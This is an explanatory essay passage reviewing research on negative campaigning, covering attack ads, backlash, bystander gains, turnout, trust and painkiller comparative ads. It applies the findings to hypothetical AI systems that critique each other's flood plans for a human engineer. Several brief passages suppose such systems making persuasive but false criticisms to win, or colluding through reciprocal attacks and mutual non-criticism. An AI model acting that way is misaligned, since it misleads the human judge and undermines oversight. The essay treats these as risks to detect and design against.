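None of these three studies could assign tone at random, and campaigns don't choose it at random. A candidate who is slipping in the polls may start attacking, which makes attacks look harmful even if they slow the decline. Comparing only candidates with the same poll numbers doesn't fully solve this, because last week's attacks have already affected this week's polls. The randomised experiments avoid the problem, so they deserve more weight on whether one attack ad works better than one positive ad, but they can't show what hundreds of attacks do over a campaign.

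### Backlash when the attacker also offers something

A contrast message might protect the attacker from backlash, because it also gives people a reason to like the attacker. *Personal attacks or policy debates?* (Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a June 2022 experiment in which 1,664 people each saw British election leaflets from two invented candidates, one Labour and one Conservative. The sitting member's leaflet was always neutral. The challenger's leaflet always contained the same praise of the challenger, and three of its four versions also attacked the opponent's policies, personal background or both.

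The personal attacks were mild. They copied the style of real British leaflets, which often present an opponent as an out-of-touch career politician who went to Oxford and has no local ties. Even so, readers rated the leaflet with a personal attack 1.7 points more negative on an eleven-point scale than the one with no attack, and they thought less of the challenger. The target's rating didn't fall and may have risen. Readers also recognised the policy attack as criticism, but it didn't change their opinion of either candidate.

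Supporters of the two candidates' parties mostly kept their opinions. The backlash came from people who supported another party or none, whom a challenger most needs to win over. In this experiment, tone mattered only when the attack was personal. The candidates were fictional and each person saw the leaflets only once, so the size of the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

In 2025 Duggan and colleagues asked 300 more people about statements from the leaflets. Respondents did think worse of a candidate who had gone to Oxford or made a career of politics, so these were real weaknesses to attack. But many also thought mentioning an opponent's background was uncivil and irrelevant, and held it against the candidate who did.

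This backlash differs from the one in Polborn and Yi's model, where voters mark an attacker down because a candidate with a good record would have talked about that record instead. In the British experiment, the challenger's self-praise was identical in every version, so the attack didn't replace anything, and readers seem to have objected to the attack's subject.

A proposer's comments resemble these leaflets, since the proposer has submitted a rival plan. If judges react like the British readers, they will mark down system A for criticising system C itself, but not for criticising C's wetland. That would discourage some useless insults, but it would also discourage system A from pointing out that C's last three plans went far over budget, which the engineer ought to know. This backlash doesn't depend on whether the criticism is true, so it can't replace a rule against false claims.

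### Why campaigns attack anyway

People who run campaigns can reply that they wouldn't keep buying attack ads if the ads didn't work. The Polarization Research Lab puts spending on campaign ads in 2022 at $2.1 billion, of which 69 percent went on attacks. Lau and colleagues quote Thomas Reynolds, who led the Republicans' campaign committee for the House of Representatives, arguing in 2006 that campaigns would run more positive ads if those moved voters as much as negative ones. Richard Romero, a former leader of the New Mexico senate, added that a campaign can watch its opponent's ratings fall while the ad is running.

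Romero's observation is probably accurate, since the meta-analysis also found that attacks lower regard for the target. But a campaign that watches only its opponent's ratings will miss the damage to its own candidate. Attacks can also get credit for gains that came before them. According to Geer's research, George H. W. Bush had closed a ten-point gap in the 1988 presidential race before the attacks began, yet many people believe that attack ads won him the election.

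Consultants also remember their successes better than their failures. For the 2005 governor's race in New Jersey, the people who had made the Swift Boat ads against John Kerry made an ad in which the Democratic candidate's former wife criticised him. The ad backfired, and a close race became an easy Democratic win.

There is direct evidence that professional judgement is unreliable here. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked people who work in politics to predict how persuasive campaign messages would be. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the professionals did no better than the public across 172 messages. Those messages were about political issues, though, and professionals might still be better at judging attacks on candidates.

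Lau and colleagues suggest that attacks seem more common than they are because people remember them. At the time, attacks made up 30 to 40 percent of campaign messages. This explanation is weaker now, because most of the ads aired in the last weeks of the 2024 federal campaigns attacked an opponent. Their other explanation, which has held up better, is that consultants credit attacks for a win because they spent most of their time writing them. A campaign needs only one or two positive themes, but it can try many criticisms on different groups of voters.

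Practitioners could make a better case for attack ads than they usually do. Suppose campaigns move money from positive ads to attacks until an extra dollar wins as many votes either way. A researcher who then compares the ads will find no difference, as Coppock and colleagues did, even though a campaign that gave up attacking would lose votes. Even small effects can matter, because a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close race. But this argument doesn't explain the similar results from experiments in which researchers wrote the ads themselves. It also depends on campaigns knowing what works, which is doubtful if they rely on intuition.

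Testing can supply that knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign with $5 million for advertising, and found that it would gain about 15,000 votes by testing several ads and running the best one. A proposer that competes in thousands of contests would get similar information at almost no expense, by seeing which of its comments came before a win. This would favour comments that persuade the judge, whether or not they are true, just as the campaigns' tests favour ads that persuade voters.

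## Who gains when one of three candidates attacks another

In a race between two candidates, a voter who turns against the target of an attack can only vote for the attacker or stay at home. If there is a third candidate, that voter can vote for them instead. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari measured how many voters do this, first in a real election and then in an invented one.

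### A mayoral race in southern Italy

The real election took place in 2015 in Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people. The mayor, Marco Galdi, was running again with centre-right support. The centre-left backed one of the two main challengers. The other, Armando Lamberti, ran with three local lists that had no official link to a national party. He agreed to let the researchers experiment with the campaign.

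Twenty of Lamberti's volunteers went door to door in the last three weeks, which no other campaign did. The researchers had randomly divided the town's 55 electoral precincts into three groups. The volunteers praised Lamberti in 18 precincts, criticised Galdi in another 18, and stayed out of the remaining 19. Lamberti didn't know which precincts heard which message.

The two leaflets looked the same except for their slogans. One promised more dialogue, competence and local services over the next five years with Lamberti. The other blamed Galdi for old politics, waste, high taxes and debt over the past five years. The doorstep script, which Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2020) printed in an online appendix, was more specific. Volunteers could mention things a determined voter could have checked, such as that Galdi had reshuffled the cabinet nine times, or that the town was paying 1,000 euros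 a day in interest on a plant it had bought and wasn't using.

The centre-left challenger, who was neither the attacker nor the target, had a vote share 3.7 percentage points higher in precincts where volunteers criticised Galdi than in those where they praised Lamberti. The difference was 2.7 points after adjusting for how the precincts voted in 2010 and who lives in them, and 4.5 points in precincts where the volunteers reached at least half the streets. Galdi did 0.4 points worse and Lamberti 0.8 points worse, but chance could easily explain both differences.

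With only 36 canvassed precincts, chance could also explain some of the bystander's gain. When the researchers reshuffled the precincts' labels 1,000 times, a gain that large appeared about 3 percent of the time. The true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to seven points. Compared with precincts that nobody canvassed, the bystander did 3.3 points better where volunteers criticised Galdi and no better where they praised Lamberti, which supports the finding.

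The source of the bystander's gain is less clear. Galdi and Lamberti together lost only 1.2 points, so if the estimates are right, most of the gain came from minor candidates, who shared almost a third of the vote. But the estimates for Galdi and Lamberti are too imprecise to rule out larger losses.

The attack was also mild, partly because Lamberti had to approve the wording. In a post-election survey of 857 voters, 35 percent of those in the negative precincts thought Lamberti's campaign had been negative, compared with 23 percent in the positive precincts. A harsher attack might have had a different effect.

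Tactical voting is another possible explanation. Lamberti finished a distant third and missed the runoff. A voter who believed Lamberti's criticism of Galdi and didn't mind the attack might still have chosen the other challenger, who seemed more likely to win.

### Why the third option collects the votes

Galasso and colleagues set out a different explanation in a simple model. Each voter likes one candidate more than the others, and also cares about each candidate's general standing, which is the same for all voters. A voter deserts their favourite only if a rival's standing is higher by enough to outweigh that extra liking.

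Suppose each of three candidates has ten supporters. The least devoted supporter gives their candidate an extra 0.5 points, the next 1.5, and so on up to 9.5. The candidates start with equal standing, so everyone votes for their favourite. Then one candidate attacks another, which lowers the target's standing by 2 points and, because of backlash, the attacker's by 3.

Two of the target's supporters liked the target by a margin of less than 2 points, so they leave. They choose the bystander because the attacker's standing has fallen even further than the target's. Three of the attacker's supporters also move to the bystander, whom they prefer to the damaged target. Without doing anything, the bystander has gone from 10 votes to 15.

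The table also shows what happens without backlash, and in a race with no third candidate.

| Contest | Effect of the attack | Target | Attacker | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates | None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three candidates | Harms the target only | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Three candidates | Harms both | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Two candidates | Harms the target only | 8 | 12 | – |
| Two candidates | Harms both | 11 | 9 | – |

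Without backlash, the two supporters the target loses have no reason to prefer the attacker to the bystander, so the table assigns one to each. The attacker therefore gains half as many votes as the same attack would win in a two-candidate race. With backlash and only two candidates, the target's and attacker's losses partly cancel, leaving a net shift of one vote.

### The invented town of Castelgufo

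The second experiment removed party loyalty and tactical voting. The researchers asked 2,971 Italians to imagine they had just moved to Castelgufo, a small tourist town about to elect a mayor. About half chose among three candidates: Baldi, the sitting mayor, and two challengers, Landi and Vanni. All three were married fathers in their forties with no party ideology, and respondents read that each had about a third of the vote. The other respondents chose between Baldi and Landi.

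Actors played the candidates in short videos. Baldi and Vanni always promoted themselves. Landi either promoted himself too, attacked Baldi calmly, or made the same attack while shouting and pounding on a table. Respondents then had to choose a candidate and could not abstain. The table shows the percentage who chose each one.

| Contest | Landi's video | Baldi (target) | Landi (attacker) | Vanni (bystander) |
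|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates | Self-praise | 34.7 | 29.4 | 35.9 |
| Three candidates | Calm attack | 30.0 | 17.0 | 53.0 |
| Three candidates | Aggressive attack | 30.7 | 14.9 | 54.4 |
| Two candidates | Self-praise | 46 | 54 | – |
| Two candidates | Calm attack | 54 | 46 | – |
| Two candidates | Aggressive attack | 67.5 | 32.5 | – |

Landi's calm attack on Baldi gave Vanni 17.1 points. Landi lost about 12 points and Baldi about 5, though Baldi's loss could be due to chance. When Vanni wasn't running, the attack helped Baldi, because respondents who disliked it had nobody else to choose.

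The attack also lowered respondents' opinion of Landi. In the three-candidate race, the share who expected Landi to be a good mayor fell from 34 to 19 percent after the calm attack. Fewer expected Landi to cooperate with neighbouring towns, and the share who considered Landi politically extreme rose from 9 to 21 percent. This backlash was stronger than the average in the 2007 review by Lau and colleagues.

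The scripts suggest a reason for the size of the swing other than dislike of attacks. In the positive video, Landi promised better public transport, better rubbish collection and a shopping centre. In the attack video, Landi blamed Baldi for poor transport, overflowing bins and blocking a shopping centre, but didn't promise to do anything about them. Vanni's video promised improvements on all three. Respondents therefore learned from Landi's attack what was wrong with the town, and had a sensible reason to choose Vanni, the only candidate with a plan to fix it.

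In the British leaflet experiment, by contrast, the challenger's self-praise was the same in every version, and an attack on policy caused no backlash. Proposers are closer to the British challenger, because the engineer will have read system A's own plan before reading its comments on B's. So the swing to a bystander plan might be much smaller than 17 points.

However, the researchers made the Castelgufo candidates nearly interchangeable, so respondents gave up little by switching. Most real voters have stronger preferences, which may be one reason the bystander in Cava de' Tirreni gained so much less. An engineer with no loyalty to any system could switch as easily as the survey respondents.

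Neither the two experiments nor the studies of real elections can show whether voters chose better, but the bystander gained without any new evidence in that candidate's favour. If system A's comment lowers the engineer's opinion of both B's wall and A itself, C's wetland becomes the favourite even if nobody has looked at it closely.

### Voters who can rank the parties

Irish voters have even more freedom to abandon both the attacker and its target. They rank candidates in order, and each district elects several, so a first choice for a small party is rarely wasted. Duggan, Crepaz and Kneafsey tested the effects of real attack videos under this system in *Going negative when spoiled for choice?* (2024). They recruited supporters of Sinn Féin and Fine Gael, two large parties that often attack each other, and showed each person a video in which one party criticised the other over housing or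 integrity.

Of 1,148 people, 49 changed their first preference after watching, 28 of the 534 who supported the target and 21 of the 614 who supported the attacker. Only six of the target's lost supporters moved to the attacker, and two of the attacker's moved to the target. The other 41 moved to uninvolved parties or independent candidates.

This looks like the pattern in Italy, but the evidence is weaker. The experiment compared each person's answers before and after the video, and some people change their answers when asked the same question twice. Everyone in the analysis initially ranked one of the two parties first, so any change counted as a loss for that party. The researchers had a control group that could have shown how many people switch anyway, but they left it out of this analysis.

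The options people switched to don't settle the question either. Respondents could rank up to nine options, so someone who replaced their first choice at random would pick an uninvolved option seven times in eight, or 88 percent of the time. Of the 49 people who switched, 41 did so, or 84 percent. The analysis also excluded 72 people who gave no first preference after the video, more than the number who switched. If the videos put some of them off voting, the analysis missed that effect.

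### Why attacks become rarer as rivals multiply

If bystanders get much of the gain from an attack, candidates with many rivals have less reason to attack. Konrad (2000) reached this conclusion in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* from a model of lobby groups that can either strengthen their own case or weaken a particular rival's, and he calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Amegashie (2013) explains in *Sabotage in Contests* that a group that strengthens its own case keeps the whole benefit, whereas a group that weakens a rival shares the benefit with every other competitor. In some models, nobody attacks once there are enough contestants.

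The rough calculation for the flood plans shows how such a cut-off could arise. With two proposers, the critic gained 50 percentage points by exposing a flaw. With three it gained about 17, and with four it would gain about 8. If finding the flaw and risking a backlash is as bad for the critic as losing 10 points, criticism is worthwhile with two or three proposers but not with four.

American primaries allow a test, because the number of serious candidates varies much more than in general elections. Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, studied television ads in primaries for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives between 2000 and 2008. They counted candidates as viable if they won at least 10 percent of the vote. The share of ads containing an attack was 41 percent with two viable candidates, 18 percent with three, 17 percent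 with four, and 12 percent with five or more, so most of the drop came with the third candidate.

The gap between races with two viable candidates and races with more remained when Gandhi and colleagues accounted for other differences, such as whether the incumbent was running and how soon the election was. The gap was widest in closely contested races.

Counting viable candidates by their final vote, however, can make two-way races look more negative than they are, because an attack that pushes a third candidate below 10 percent turns a three-way race into a two-way race in the data. Counting every name on the ballot avoids this problem but includes candidates with no chance. On that count, two-candidate races still had more attacks, but the gap shrank from 23 points to about 15, and races with four names were nearly as negative as races with two. A third candidate probably discourages attacks,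 but the evidence that each further candidate discourages them more is weak.

Candidates from the same party might also hold back because the party wants a clean contest, and a candidate in a crowded race has more colleagues to offend. Gandhi and colleagues reasoned that an agreement to hold back should collapse once somebody breaks it. After the first attack, the opponent hit back in 51 percent of two-candidate races. In three-candidate races, where either of two opponents could have replied, one did so only 21 percent of the time. This favours the spillover explanation but doesn't rule out party pressure, since a candidate who keeps quiet after someone else's attack may still earn the party's gratitude.

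Contestants also choose their targets. According to Amegashie, two theoretical studies found that the most able contestant attracts the most sabotage, as the biggest threat to everyone else. A study of 1,422 judo fights fits this, because weaker fighters used more unsporting moves to block an attack, mostly against stronger opponents. Comments on flood plans would probably concentrate on whichever plan looks most likely to win. A real flaw in that plan matters most to the decision, but a false claim about it also does the most harm. If the engineer rejects the favourite, they may turn to a plan that nobody thought worth criticising.

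### Useful criticism becomes rarer too

System A gains no more from a true comment about the flooded village than from an equally persuasive false one, and it shares the gain with system C either way. With more proposers, the gain is shared more widely, so a town that invites thirty in the hope that they will check each other may get very little checking.

The engineer would also learn less when nobody attacks a plan. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 plans had a serious flaw, but only 10 percent of the unattacked plans did. Suppose more proposers join and rivals make allegations only a quarter as often, against 20 percent of the flawed plans and 5 percent of the sound ones. An allegation is as informative as before, because flawed plans are still four times as likely to attract one. But 24 flawed plans and about 66 sound ones now go unattacked, so an unattacked plan has a 27 percent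 chance of a serious flaw, only slightly below the 30 percent the engineer started with.

The town could restore the incentive to criticise by comparing the plans two at a time, so that whatever one proposer loses the other gains. But that would also make false attacks more rewarding. The town could instead reward a proposer for each flaw that the engineer confirms. A false claim would then earn nothing, and the reward wouldn't shrink as the number of rivals grows. This would only work for flaws that somebody can confirm.

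Proposers could also recover the lost gain by making deals. Galasso and colleagues point out that one candidate could attack a rival on behalf of a bystander, in return for a reward such as the vice presidency. They think such deals are hard to enforce, because the winner can break the promise. Proposers that compete repeatedly would find them easier to enforce. System A could attack B to help C this month, and stop if C didn't return the favour next month. The town could check for such deals by seeing whether A criticises B more harshly when C is also competing.

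## Whether attacks lower trust in every candidate

The Italian voters who turned against both the attacker and the target still had someone else to vote for. If attacks make people think less of every candidate, some of them may not vote at all. *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?* (Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues, 1994) reports an experiment that changed only the tone of a political ad within a broadcast. The negative version cut intentions to vote by 5 percent. It also made viewers more cynical about the electoral process and about whether officials respond to the public. Unlike a backlash against one attacker, this loss would also affect candidates who had never attacked anyone.

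### The dispute over turnout

Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996), in *Going Negative*, describe the same pattern in the 1992 Senate elections. Turnout averaged 57 percent where both candidates stayed positive, 52.4 percent where the tone was mixed, and 49.7 percent where both relied on attacks. Adjusting for other factors reduced the gap between positive and negative races from 7.3 points to 4.5, which is close to the experimental result.

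There are three possible explanations for lower turnout after attacks. The target's supporters may stay at home because that is easier than switching sides, voters may come to dislike both candidates, or they may lose respect for the election itself. In the first case, general trust may not have fallen, and we can't tell from turnout figures alone which explanation is right.

Wattenberg and Brians (1996), in *Negative Campaign Advertising*, tried to reproduce the Senate figures from official returns and found serious errors. In Ohio's negative race, the original data showed 9.4 percent of presidential voters skipping the Senate contest, but the official returns showed 2.8 percent. The original data had apparently left out votes for minor candidates. With the complete returns, voters skipped positive and negative races at almost the same rate. Turnout was still higher in the positive races,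 but the difference was no longer significant after Wattenberg and Brians accounted for registration rules and low turnout in the South.

They also found that Americans who remembered negative ads were more likely to vote. In a national survey, 84 percent of people who recalled a specific attack ad from the presidential campaign said they had voted. So did 82 percent of people who complained that there were too many attacks, compared with 76 percent of those who didn't complain. People who follow politics are more likely both to remember ads and to vote, and adjusting for interest in the campaign and news reading may not remove that difference completely. The survey is therefore weak evidence that attacks increase turnout. The errors in the Senate data, however, are a good reason to ignore the original Senate result, although neither problem affects the 1994 experiment.

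Finkel and Geer (1998), in *A Spot Check*, argued that attacks probably discourage some people from voting and lead others to vote by informing them, so there is little reason to expect a large overall effect. Brooks (2006), in *The Resilient Voter*, noted that the critics' methods differed so much from those of the original research that it was hard to tell who was right.

Lau and colleagues combined 57 tests in their 2007 review and found an average effect of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. If about half of an electorate votes, a five-point fall in turnout is an effect of about −0.1. The average for intended turnout was only −0.02, with a standard error of 0.02, so a typical fall of five points is very unlikely. Yet Lau and colleagues cite Brooks's count of 186 newspaper and magazine articles from 2000 to 2005, of which 65 percent concluded that attacks reduce turnout and 6 percent that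 they might increase it.

Nearly all of this research was American. Maier, Stier and Dian (2025), in *Negative campaigning and electoral mobilization*, studied 13 German state elections between 2021 and 2024. They asked 2,587 candidates how far mutual attacks had marked the campaign, and how often they had attacked opponents and been attacked by them. They compared the answers with turnout in 766 constituencies. Turnout was 2.5 percentage points higher where candidates described the overall campaign as very negative than where they described it as hardly negative. For attacks between the local candidates, the difference was 3.3 points.

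The local result was no longer significant when Maier and colleagues used only constituencies where at least two candidates had answered, although the difference for the overall campaign grew to 4.1 points. An election that people care about may attract more attacks and more voters. The researchers allowed for turnout at the previous election and the closeness of the race, but these don't fully measure how much was at stake.

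The German study didn't measure voters' trust in the candidates. Higher turnout doesn't mean that trust survived, because someone who has just heard that a candidate is dangerous may vote out of fear of that candidate.

### Small losses that may add up

Lau and colleagues also collected studies that measured trust directly. The table gives their fully corrected effects. Negative numbers mean lower turnout or worse attitudes. Political efficacy is people's sense that they can influence politics.

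| Outcome | Findings | Effect (d) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended turnout | 21 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Actual turnout | 36 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Political efficacy | 21 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Public mood | 10 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

The losses of efficacy and trust are too consistent to be due to chance, but they are very small. The loss of trust is the same size as the gain in knowledge that the same review found, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss only one of them as trivial.

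These averages combine experiments and surveys, and the experiments found more harm than the surveys did. Surveys may miss real effects, or people may react more strongly to an ad in a laboratory than they would at home.

Efficacy, trust and satisfaction also fell further when people saw more negative ads. This is the main reason not to dismiss the losses, because voters see attacks at every election and the losses could add up. If each campaign lowered trust by 0.07 standard deviations and none of that wore off, ten campaigns would lower it by 0.7, a large effect. If half the accumulated loss wore off before each new election, the total would never exceed 0.14. The review can't show which is closer to the truth, though Lau and colleagues call the long-run implications "fairly alarming". An engineer who judged plans every week would have less time to recover between contests than a voter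 does.

Geer suggests that news coverage of attack ads, rather than the ads themselves, may be responsible for the loss of trust. A private contest between proposers has no such coverage, so if Geer is right, the loss should be smaller there.

### Incivility, personal attacks and disputes about facts

Averages like these combine polite criticism with insults. In *The Impact of Online Political Conflict Frames on Party Evaluations*, van der Goot, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) separated the two in a Dutch experiment with 1,376 people. Each participant read an invented Facebook post by either GroenLinks, a left-wing opposition party, or VVD, a right-wing governing party. Most of the posts criticised the other party's plans for dealing with nitrogen pollution, a hotly debated issue at the time.

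The researchers varied four features independently. Uncivil posts contained phrases such as "This is madness!", and personal ones accused the other party's leader of lacking the courage to debate. The dispute was either about what would be fair or about facts, such as whether the other party relied on incorrect measurements. In ordinary disputes the parties shared basic principles, while in deep ones they disagreed even on those. The table shows how each feature changed readers' opinions.

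| Feature of the post | Warmth towards the attacker (0–100) | Trust in the attacker (1–7) | Trust in politicians (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil instead of civil | −3.41 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| With a personal attack instead of without | −1.04 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Deep instead of ordinary | −1.19 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| About facts instead of fairness | −1.82 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

Only three of these twelve differences were statistically significant. Incivility lowered warmth towards the attacker and trust in them, and disputes about facts lowered trust in politicians generally.

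The effect of factual disputes matters most for proposers, because "your rainfall figures are wrong" is among the most useful criticisms one could make of another. It would be a serious side effect if such comments made the engineer distrust all the plans. But the evidence for this is thin. The researchers hadn't predicted the result, and even if none of the features had any effect, twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 46 percent of the time. The Dutch readers also couldn't tell which party had the right measurements, so they had good reason to doubt both, while an engineer who can check the rainfall records has less reason to doubt every plan.

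A smaller group of about 80 people read a friendly post about working with farmers instead. Readers of the critical posts trusted politicians 0.14 points less than this group did. The difference wasn't significant, because with so few people in the friendly group the margin of error was about 0.2 points. Van der Goot and colleagues suggest that voters may be resilient, numb to conflict, or already too distrustful for one more post to matter. But the result is also compatible with the small average loss in the 2007 review. The experiment's own estimate, about 0.15 standard deviations, is twice as large.

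The personal attack in the Dutch experiment did the attacker little or no harm, whereas the one in the British leaflet experiment caused a clear backlash. The British leaflets mentioned where the opponent had studied, which many readers thought irrelevant. The Dutch posts said that the opponent avoided debate, which may bear on how well a politician does the job. Readers may object more to irrelevance than to personal criticism itself, although neither experiment tested this.

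Voters in American Senate races seem to make a similar distinction between useful criticism, made in an appropriate manner, and harsh, irrelevant mudslinging (Kahn and Kenney 1999, *Do Negative Campaigns Mobilize or Suppress Turnout?*). Kahn and Kenney found that turnout was higher with legitimate criticism and lower with shrill attacks that lacked evidence. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether the tone or the lack of evidence kept people at home.

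Voters who think campaigns are lying may lose the most trust. Franz Reiter and Jörg Matthes studied "dirty campaigning", which includes false information, misleading accusations and personal attacks, before Vienna's 2020 state election. They surveyed 524 people about two months before the vote and again in the last days of the campaign, according to *Dirty campaigning increases distrust in politicians and decreases trust in democracy* (Hedrih, 2024). Those who saw more dirty campaigning at first were angrier, more frustrated and more disgusted with the campaign, and trusted politicians less. Seeing more of it wasn't directly linked to less trust in democracy, but frustrated people did trust democracy less, so dirty campaigning may reduce that trust by frustrating voters.

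The survey measured what people thought the campaigns were doing, and someone who already distrusts politicians is more likely to see a misleading accusation as a lie. Distrust could cause the perception as well as result from it. The survey can't show how much of the distrust came from false claims, because the definition includes several tactics.

### Whether a referee protects trust

Trust in election results is different from trust in politicians. Kelechi Amakoh, a doctoral researcher at Michigan State University, studied trust in results in 18 African countries and summarised the findings in *Ugly campaigns hurt voter trust. Weak institutions make it worse* (Good Authority, 2025). The study combined public opinion surveys with experts' ratings of how negative the media's campaign coverage was and a measure of each election commission's independence. People trusted the results less where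 coverage was more negative, but the difference was much smaller in countries with a strong, independent commission.

*Beyond the Headlines* (2025), a journal article, attributes the loss to cynicism. The evidence from the 18 countries is correlational, and countries with independent commissions differ from the others in many ways, including how often past elections were fraudulent. If the commission does make the difference, many countries lack that protection. *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026) reports that only 38 percent of people across 38 African countries trust their electoral commission "somewhat" or "a lot".

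A third party that corrects individual attacks can also do harm. After the 1988 election, American journalists began checking campaign ads in "ad-watch" reports, which were well established by 1992. Ansolabehere and Iyengar tested three CNN reports that each replayed an ad and labelled it "FALSE" or "MISLEADING" in red capitals. Viewers became more favourable to the candidate whose ad was criticised. Among independents, 29 percent of those who saw a report had high confidence in government, compared with 38 percent of those who didn't. Republicans' and Democrats' sense of political influence didn't change significantly.

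Ansolabehere and Iyengar thought the reports might have failed because they repeated the ad, discussed the issue in the candidate's terms, or looked like an unfair attack by the media. Three reports from one campaign can't settle the matter, and Wattenberg and Brians cite another experiment suggesting that ad-watch columns helped people think critically about ads. Still, a town could easily avoid the suspected mistakes. A reviewer could check the comments from all three systems and remove any false claims before the engineer reads them, which journalists can't do once an ad has aired.

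### When people are right to lose trust

These studies treat falling trust as damage, but people sometimes have good reason to trust less. In an essay in Political Communication, Alessandro Nai argues that negative campaigning is probably harmful overall, but accepts that attacks exposing corruption or abuse of power can be morally right whatever their effects. Nai adds that the anxiety they cause may make voters think more critically. A voter who learns that the mayor took bribes ought to trust the mayor less, and if three of the last four mayors took bribes, the voter ought to be wary of the next one too.

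The same objection applies to the Vienna survey. Reiter and Matthes chose that election partly because several parties were using dirty tactics, so voters who noticed and trusted politicians less may have been right to do so. The African results can be read similarly. Where a government controls the election commission, people have good reason to doubt the result, and hostile coverage may have drawn attention to a real problem. If attacks helped people tell honest elections from dishonest ones, trust would fall most where commissions are weak, which is what Amakoh found. But the same pattern would appear if a strong commission reassured people who had no way of judging the count.

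The Dutch result is harder to defend in this way. If it's real, one party's post about another's figures lowered trust in politicians generally, including those in the many other parties in parliament that had no part in the dispute. Trusting those politicians less makes sense only if the dispute is evidence about them too.

Attacks can also distort trust without lowering it on average. Nai describes experiments in which Americans who read about a candidate attacking an opponent felt warmer towards their own party and colder towards the other. If someone's ratings of the two parties go from 7 and 3 to 8 and 2, the average is still 5, but that person is less likely to listen to fair criticism of their own side. An engineer with no favourite supplier should be less prone to this distortion.

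None of these studies measured how trustworthy the politicians were, but a town could check whether its plans deserved the trust they lost. It could ask the engineer to rate C's wetland plan before and after reading an exchange between A and B that doesn't mention C, then have an independent expert assess the plan. If the engineer rates plans like C's lower after such exchanges, and experts keep finding those plans sound, the exchanges are reducing trust the proposers deserve.

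## Painkiller advertisements that named their rivals

The gains and losses from an attack in an election can't be added up, because votes and trust have no common unit. Firms' gains and losses can be measured in dollars, and Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) estimated them for over-the-counter painkillers in the US in *Push-Me Pull-You*. Co-author Jura Liaukonyte watched over 4,000 television ads from 2001 to 2005 and recorded which brands each ad compared its product with. The researchers matched these records to monthly sales and to spending on each ad.

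Six brands advertised nationally. Tylenol led with 31 percent of their combined sales, followed by Advil with 24 percent and Aleve with 22. The other three had 7 or 8 percent each. The table shows what they spent over the whole period, in millions of dollars.

| Advertiser | Praising itself | Attacking Tylenol | Attacking other brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 359 | – | 78 |
| Advil | 92 | 160 | 22 |
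| Aleve | 43 | 132 | under 1 |
| Excedrin | 158 | 20 | 4 |
| Bayer | 105 | 16 | 14 |
| Motrin | 57 | 0 | 38 |

About two thirds of all attack spending targeted Tylenol, the market leader. Advil and Aleve both attacked it in every one of the 58 months. Motrin never did, because the same company owned both brands. For the same reason, Bayer did not attack Aleve. If a town invites several proposers from one AI company, they might also never criticise each other.

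Some ads were hard to classify. When an ad attacked two brands, Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2008) assigned half its cost to each, as they explain in *Supplement to Push-Me Pull-You*. They counted claims against "all other regular" painkillers as self-praise, and found that counting them as attacks instead made little difference.

### Working backwards from spending

The researchers assumed that firms spend their advertising money sensibly, and worked out how much the attacks must harm rivals to be worth buying. They didn't measure how sales changed after each attack.

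In their model, a comparative ad has a *push* effect, which raises buyers' opinion of the sponsor, and a *pull* effect, which lowers their opinion of the target. The sponsor's gain from the pull depends on the *diversion ratio*, the share of a brand's lost customers who go to a particular rival. If Advil raises its price and loses 100 customers, and 15 of them switch to Tylenol, the diversion ratio from Advil to Tylenol is 0.15.

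Suppose brands J and K each sell a million packs a month, the diversion ratio is 0.25 in both directions, and the push of an attack is half as strong as that of ordinary self-promotion. J will keep buying self-promotion until the last $1,000 brings in only $1,000. Another $1,000 spent attacking K must bring in as much, or J would do better to promote itself. The push brings in $500, so the pull must bring in the other $500.

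To see how badly the pull must hurt K, suppose that a one-cent price rise would lose J 4,000 customers, 1,000 of them to K. These 1,000 people find the two brands almost equally good, so if K instead became worse by the equivalent of one cent, about 1,000 such people would move from K to J. J could then raise its price by a quarter of a cent and still have as many customers as before. So J gains a quarter of whatever K loses on each pack. To make $500 on a million packs, J needs to gain 0.05 cents a pack, so the attack must make K worse by 0.2 cents a pack. K would have to cut its price by that much to keep its customers, which would reduce its profit by $2,000.

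The push also harms K. It makes J more attractive by 0.05 cents a pack, so K must cut its price by a quarter of that to keep its customers, losing another $125. In total, J's $1,000 has done $2,125 of harm, or about $2.13 per dollar.

The general formula for the harm done by one more dollar of attack is

harm = (s<sub>K</sub> / s<sub>J</sub>) × [(1 − λ) / d<sub>JK</sub> + λ × d<sub>KJ</sub>]

where s is a brand's market share, λ is the strength of the push compared with self-promotion, d<sub>JK</sub> is the diversion ratio from the attacker to the target, and d<sub>KJ</sub> is the ratio in the other direction. In the example this is 1 × [0.5 / 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25], or 2.125.

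The formula largely determines the answer. If both diversion ratios were 0.1, the harm would be $5.05, and if they were 0.5, it would be $1.25. For two brands of equal share with a push of one half, the harm can't fall below $1, whatever the diversion ratio. So it isn't surprising that the researchers found attacks did more harm than they cost. If only a few of the target's lost customers go to the attacker, a sensible firm won't attack unless the attack does a lot of damage.

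But firms may not advertise sensibly. Political professionals did no better than the public at predicting which messages persuade, and painkiller marketers may be no better at judging their own attacks. If they overestimated what those attacks achieved, the formula would also overestimate the harm.

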